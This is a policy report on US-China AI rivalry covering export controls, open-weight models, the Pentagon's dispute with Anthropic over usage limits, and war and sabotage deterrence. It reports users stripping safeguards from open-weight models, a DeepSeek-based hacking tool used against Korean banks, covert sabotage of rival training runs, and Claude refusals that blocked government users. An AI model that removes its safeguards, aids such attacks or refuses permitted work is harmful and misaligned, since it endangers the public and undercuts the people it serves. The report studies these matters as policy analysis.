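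The American models tested alongside Kimi K3 were much better at hacking, which complicates the idea that the main danger is Chinese. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 was less capable but did not refuse to help, while the safety of the American models depends on their safeguards working. A government that publishes only its tests of Chinese models leaves out the systems with the greatest capacity for harm.

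### Competing forums

As Washington lost interest in global agreements, China promoted its own. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025, President Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

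Chinese state media and commentators argued that the United States sought talks on AI that September because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, partly through these partnerships. The timing is consistent with this, but the spread of powerful Chinese models over the same months could also explain the American interest in talks. One commentator, Chen Xia, also accused Washington of wanting global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. American officials make similar accusations about China's plans, so each government has a reason to distrust any forum in which the other has most of the influence.

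The United Nations (UN) could in principle be a more neutral forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The following month, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

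China Focus calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles in 2023. The United States did reverse its role, but China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its position changed much less. China also gives up little by supporting multilateral oversight as long as no multilateral body can restrict a Chinese model.

The international network of safety institutes still works on shared testing methods. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its limited role, since the network can recommend how to test a model but not what a government should do with the result.

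| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | The wording of voluntary declarations |
| International network of institutes | Government testing bodies, without China's | Shared testing methods |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | What its scientific assessments conclude |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states | Nothing binding |
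| China's partnerships | China and 28 countries | Cooperation among themselves |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join | Whatever powers its members agree to give it |

None of the existing forums can inspect a laboratory or stop a release. A government that wants to block a dangerous model has to use its own laws, as the United States did when it applied export controls to Fable 5.

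## Chip controls and open-weight models

The United States has mostly used export controls on the chips that train and run AI, though it also used them on a model, Fable 5, in June 2026. Supporters say the chip controls protect national security and preserve a lead that gives American developers time to be careful. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips but still release strong open-weight models, and chip controls do not stop those models from spreading.

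### Why governments control chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to train a frontier model. Chips are easier to control at a border than algorithms or data, because they have to be physically shipped and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Algorithms and data can cross a border as files without passing through customs.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia dominates their design, Taiwan manufactures much of the world's supply, and the most advanced factories depend on equipment from a handful of countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Almost every high-end chip is also made using some American technology. The US uses that connection to apply its law to chips made abroad, so a foreign factory may need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer. US officials can ask who will use the chips and refuse the licence.

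The difficult part is deciding which chips to control. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden administration's controls, finds that the first rules relied too heavily on how fast chips could exchange data. Manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. The administration also underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips. If a permitted chip is a quarter as fast as a banned one, a developer can in principle use four times as many and pay for the extra electricity. China has been adding electricity capacity quickly, which makes this workaround easier.

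### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. They blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them a landmark in US-China relations. Later changes both tightened and loosened the controls.

| Date | US action | China's access |
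|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Updates the 2022 rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts sales to 140 more companies and organisations, and rewards allies that adopt similar controls | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | Tighter on paper |
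| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the December 2024 measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the H200 decision gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, which helps it develop better frontier models.

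Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. A company in Shanghai could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, without any chips entering China. It was unclear how far the Commerce Department could regulate this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power to regulate such remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

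The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access on 16 November, before the bill became law and three days before Trump and President Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is unusual for a Commerce rule and fits reports of a split in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip sales earlier that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

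The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
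- Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, except for some sales to American-owned companies.
- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and an H200 scores about 15,800. The limit is about 760 H200s, either in one data centre or across several linked ones. It would apply to a large training project but not to smaller customers.

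Congress may go further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chip-making equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Blackwell is one generation newer than the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case. The House could vote that week, but until the bill becomes law, the November rule is the main new restriction in force.

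### The safety case for the controls

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead. Supporters can base one safety argument on each of these reasons, and a third on the bargaining power that controls give the United States.

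A longer lead would give American developers more time for testing, though chip controls do not require them to use it that way. The controls may also make rivals more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.2. If controls lengthened the lead to 0.15 and changed nothing else, the level would rise to 0.3. If they also raised enmity to 0.75, it would remain at 0.2 despite the longer lead.

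Keeping chips from dangerous users works best against projects that need very large numbers of chips, such as training a new frontier model or running thousands of AI agents at once. It does much less against a criminal group that downloads a trained model and runs it on a few rented machines.

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted safety rules, and chip tracking might help governments check such an agreement. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would make the American position firmer, but it would leave the president with less to offer. AI safety also competes with other goals in these negotiations. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) notes that a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching when the November rule came out. If the United States relaxed its controls in exchange for minerals, it could not offer the same concession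 for AI safety.

### What the controls may cost

Controls give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the 2022 controls were meant to keep Chinese factories on much older technology. (A smaller number generally means a more advanced chip.) In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China concluded that Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology, but that China still could not make frontier AI chips at the scale or sophistication it needed (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

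It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. China had announced its ambition to lead in AI five years before they began, and it would probably have subsidised chips anyway. But the controls left Chinese developers with fewer alternatives to domestic chips, which must have helped companies such as Huawei. Selling H200s to China reduces the incentive to buy domestic chips but gives Chinese developers useful compute immediately.

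Smuggling is another problem with chip controls. Since 2024 the US government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, as part of an inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China. The case became a political scandal in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was also under pressure from reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling.

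Beijing's statements show the effect on trust. In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, a Chinese spokesman complained of "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings (PTI, 2026, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*). The presidents still met that week and discussed AI, and Trump announced an agreement on joint guardrails. The new controls did not stop the talks, but they may have made China less willing to accept inspections or to believe that an American safety proposal was sincere.

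### How far behind China is in compute

Abiri's estimate that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity is only a rough measure of the gap. A count of chips inside each country would miss those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore, and probably most of the smuggled ones. It would also include American chips that serve customers around the world. A national total does not show how much compute the best-equipped developer can put into one project, which is what matters for a race to superintelligence.

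A tenfold gap in compute budgets also seems to matter less than one might expect. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so it grows tenfold in roughly 22 months. If money for compute were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth of the budget would be nearly two years behind, but Chinese models have trailed by months. Better algorithms, published research, copying from stronger models and hidden access to chips could all explain the difference.

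Figures for smuggling are weaker still. The headline of an investigation by The Information, shown alongside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, put Nvidia chip sales to China connected with the Megaspeed affair at more than $7 billion. At an assumed price of $35,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips. But the figure covers several years of sales, and it does not show how many chips were sold in breach of the rules or ended up in China. Smugglers keep no public records, so estimates rely on court cases, shipping data and informants, which reveal only part of the trade. The figure is large enough to show that enforcement matters, but it does not show what share of China's compute is illegal.

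### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A company that keeps its weights secret has to run the model for every customer, which takes a lot of chips. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. This suits a developer that cannot buy enough chips to serve all its customers. Foreign companies unwilling to send their customers' data to China can also use the model, and outside programmers improve it for free. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quoted by The News, concluded that this open ecosystem lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

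The Chinese government also sees a strategic benefit. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a plan to combine cheap exports with an ecosystem that users find hard to leave. The chairmen conclude that open release is a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on Chinese technology, and that the companies have begun to make money from this dependence. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

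These explanations are compatible. A company with few chips and little name recognition abroad would have good reason to give its model away even without encouragement from Beijing. State support makes it easier to keep doing so at a loss. The policy could change, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Open release weakens chip controls because the controls target training, while the finished model is a file anyone can download. A Chinese company can train a model on rented, smuggled or domestic chips and release it, and users in any country can then run it on chips that were never restricted. The controls can delay the model and make it less capable, but they cannot limit who uses it after release.

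Releasing a model's weights also makes safety problems harder to fix. When testers find a dangerous weakness in a closed model, the developer can change the model or block the user. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The House chairmen report that users can strip safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. People can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it hard to find. Removing a dangerous ability before release, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offers more protection than training a model to refuse, although a determined user may be able to train the ability back in.

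In the autumn of 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker did not need the Chinese government's help or many chips.

### The House inquiry into American users

The chairmen, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month inquiry. It compares Chinese AI models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

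The inquiry used three American companies as case studies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

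Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not show how widely American companies use these models. The committees described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The case studies show that large companies rely on Chinese models for everyday work, but not how common this is across the economy. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

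The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically;
- build an American open-weight alternative.

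These are proposals, and the bans would not stop Airbnb from continuing to use Qwen for customer support. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Accusations of copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American competitors' models without permission, though developers may freely distil their own. An earlier House report found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In April 2026 the White House alleged that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, this involves querying a closed model tens of thousands of times to imitate its behaviour. The chairmen's November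 report adds that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a query comes from.

Fraudulent accounts are good evidence that a company tried to copy a model, but much weaker evidence of how much the copying helped. The chairmen conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Part of their evidence is classified, though, and measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. The accusers also have an interest in the conclusion, since American companies want protection from cheap competitors.

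If the chairmen are right, their finding weakens the race argument, because a rival that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. Politicians who say China is mostly copying therefore need to explain why it would race ahead if American companies paused for a few months. They might answer that copying speeds up only part of the work, and that Chinese companies could continue more slowly on their own.

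### Security, commerce and safety

Objections to Chinese AI concern several different dangers, though the debate often treats them as one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) separates the Chinese state's direct use of AI from the spread of Chinese models and the dependence this creates. Misuse by other people is also worth separating, because the remedies differ.

| Concern | Kind | What would help |
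|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model sends Americans' data to China | Security | Running it on American servers |
| A model in a power grid behaves in a hidden, harmful way | Security | Testing it, or barring it from such uses |
| American companies come to depend on a foreign supplier | Commercial | A competitive American model |
| Chinese companies copy American models | Mostly commercial | Blocking fraudulent accounts, or penalties |
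| Criminals remove a model's safeguards and use it for attacks | Safety | Testing and precautions before release |
| A developer loses control of a model during training | Safety | Containment and oversight of the developer |

The House proposals deal mainly with the first four. Airbnb and DoorDash had already addressed much of the first by running the models in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of data reaching China. An American open-weight model would solve the commercial problem, but if it could hack as well as the best Chinese model, criminals could misuse it in the same way.

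Chip controls affect the last two concerns indirectly, by delaying dangerous models, but the delay can be short. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. CNAS recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. By that standard, a five-month lead gives little protection once the leading model is itself dangerous. Barring Chinese models from American government contracts would not have protected the South Korean banks either. A rule against this kind of misuse would have to apply before developers publish the weights and cover American releases too.

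## Military demand, deterrence and human control

The United States restricts chip exports partly to keep advanced AI away from China's armed forces, and it wants its own forces to use the best American models. Military competition makes a government want new models quickly, because an enemy may adopt them first. The government also wants suppliers to drop their own restrictions, because commanders fear a model will refuse an instruction during an operation. It also runs models on classified networks, where suppliers cannot see how the military uses them. In 2026 the demand for fewer restrictions led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

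### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million.

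The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that steers the model towards human intentions, monitoring that can interrupt harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had a weaker monitor that recorded risk scores but could not interrupt activity, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Its usage policy was also looser, allowing offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

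In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

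Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds. The company's testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law offered too little protection. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

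The Pentagon replied that the president and the officials he appoints decide how the country fights, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested that officials call them during an operation to ask for an exception to one of its limits. This is a serious practical objection because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

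Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable a model during a war or secretly change how it behaved. The evidence for this was much weaker. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or switch off a model it has delivered, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon asked whether a use of the model was legal, while Anthropic also asked whether the model could do the job reliably and whether the law was adequate. American policy did not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, required only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a weapon could meet the Pentagon's standard even if Anthropic considered the model unreliable or the law inadequate.

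### The government's measures and the rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

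Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designation in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

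| Measure | Court | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | District court, San Francisco | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | District court, San Francisco | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Appeals court, Washington | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

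Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The timing supported the finding of retaliation, since nobody in the record had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin saw this as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

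The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military buys AI during a war.

In September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. They left it to the president and the defence secretary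 to balance the risks.

The courts also interpreted Claude's past refusals differently. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, in which the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals like these are a good reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, but weak evidence that its maker is a threat to national security.

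On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc. The designation is probably narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers said that the designation there did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

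### What the dispute means for safety limits

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the parties disagreed about what else the government could do to a company that refused its terms. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company might give up a $200 million contract to keep a safety limit, but few would risk billions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when seeking a rehearing, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

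Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument is persuasive for limits that a supplier could interpret or change during an operation, but less so for two written limits that both sides knew about before they signed.

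Michael's memo was about control over American operations, including one already under way. Rivalry with China was not the Pentagon's main stated reason for any of this. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, according to a Fox News headline, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Competition with China probably makes the Pentagon more impatient with suppliers, but a government at war would want unrestricted models anyway.

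The demand for speed also continued after the quarrel. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, five weeks after Trump's order. In mid-April, news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### How AI could make war more likely

Rendall and colleagues see war as one of the three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Because fighting destroys lives and resources, two states can usually both do better by making a deal. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who explained in 1995 why states may still fail to make one.

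Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.45 from fighting, so both would prefer to split the prize equally. If each believes it has a 60% chance, each expects 0.55 and will not accept less, so no split can satisfy both.

AI makes this kind of double optimism more likely because tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its weapons. During a crisis, its leaders might have very little time to make sense of large amounts of AI-generated data, some of it deceptive.

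A sudden shift in power can cause war even when both sides judge their strength correctly. Suppose winning a war is worth 1 to each of two rival states, and fighting it would lose each side 0.1. One state has an even chance of winning today but would have only a 10% chance after its rival's AI breakthrough. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to that state. After the breakthrough, the rival could expect 0.8 from a war, so it would have no reason to leave the weaker state more than 0.2. The rival might promise more, but nothing would force it to keep the promise, so the other state has a reason to attack before the breakthrough.

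If war cost each side 0.6, however, attacking now would be worth −0.1, and the state would do better to wait. A nuclear war would cost far more than the prize in most disputes, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start one over AI research. But this deterrent depends on each side's nuclear weapons surviving an attack. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences almost perfect. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts, and others expect spying to erase any advantage quickly. The fear may be dangerous even if it is mistaken, since leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive have a reason to use them early in a crisis.

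Faster weapons also leave less time for decisions, so governments may hand more decisions to machines. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to this. A weaker state that is losing ground may find an automatic response attractive, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI programmed to treat opponents as purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

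AI could also make war less likely by giving leaders better information and helping to monitor arms control agreements. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The case for a higher risk of war rests on theory and comparisons with older technologies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project but cannot risk a war might try to sabotage the project instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, based a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

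Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that makes a bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage, because its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of its AI. This threat should deter states from trying. Rivals could start with spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run without being noticed. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and that the threat of sabotage already shapes the competition to some extent.

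Sabotage has to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can work after the enemy has struck. The attacking country must notice the project, dare to attack and succeed, all in time. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the project would be stopped only about 51% of the time. A government that expected to dominate the world if its project succeeded might accept those odds.

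Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to see each other's AI progress. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that this progress is much harder to see than a missile launch. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is serving customers or training a model that improves itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies, and suggest that rivals could also agree to inspections. Spying may work for now because AI companies' security is weak. But many people who want American leadership also want much tighter security at the laboratories, which would make spying harder and this kind of deterrence less reliable.

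Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. A developer can keep copies of its model and spread training across several sites, so an attack may only delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage, but Iran repaired the damage and continued enriching uranium. Repeated delays could still be useful if the two sides used the time to reach an agreement.

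Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power just to stop AI research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A threat to attack would therefore be most credible when a rival's AI was visibly improving itself, when there may be very little time left to act.

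To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous AI project, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the strategy would bring stability. An attack on a power station could cut power to hospitals as well as computers, and the victim might retaliate against something unrelated to AI. If each side expects covert sabotage, it may also mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack.

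In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics by arguing that deterrence may be imperfect but the alternatives are worse. That is a reasonable argument against an open race to dominate, but it does not show that the four conditions hold. Deterrence by sabotage should work best against a slow project in one enormous data centre, and worst against a sudden improvement in algorithms that a company can test on computers it already has. The threat of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to hide and disperse its work, which would make later threats less effective and safety inspections harder.

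### What the United States and China have said about human control

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's written account. China's account contains the same commitment, and both say that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The leaders did not sign a treaty, and neither account defines human control or provides a way to check it.

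After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That wording is about AI in general and does not confirm what Bessent said about military decisions.

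| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions made with AI |
| Standard | Human control | Human involvement |
| In writing | Yes, in both governments' accounts | No, only China's general phrase about AI |
| Way to check it | None | None |

Bessent's version covers more decisions but requires less of the people who make them. A soldier who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may have no real control over the result. The 2024 commitment has a similar weakness, because a president could base the final decision on a false alarm from an AI warning system.

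Neither commitment limits what AI systems may advise or how capable they may become, and neither sets a minimum time for people to check the advice. They also do not forbid an attack on a rival's data centres or bind other nuclear powers such as Russia. Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous warfare was narrower than Bessent's promise in that it covered only one company's models, but it was a written term in a contract. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on that term.

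## How AI companies invoke rivals and revise their safety commitments

In February 2026, while refusing to drop its two limits on military use, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It cited its competitors as the reason. AI companies also tell governments that strict rules would help China, and their own safety policies allow them to take fewer precautions if another developer does. Later in 2026, several of them asked for a slowdown that would apply to everyone.

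### China in the companies' lobbying

In March 2025 companies sent the Trump administration their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and referred to China in arguing for its proposals on all five. It argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws burden only the American companies. On copyright, it warned that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

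OpenAI proposed that companies that volunteer to work with the federal government on testing should be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI was therefore using China to argue for voluntary rather than compulsory testing.

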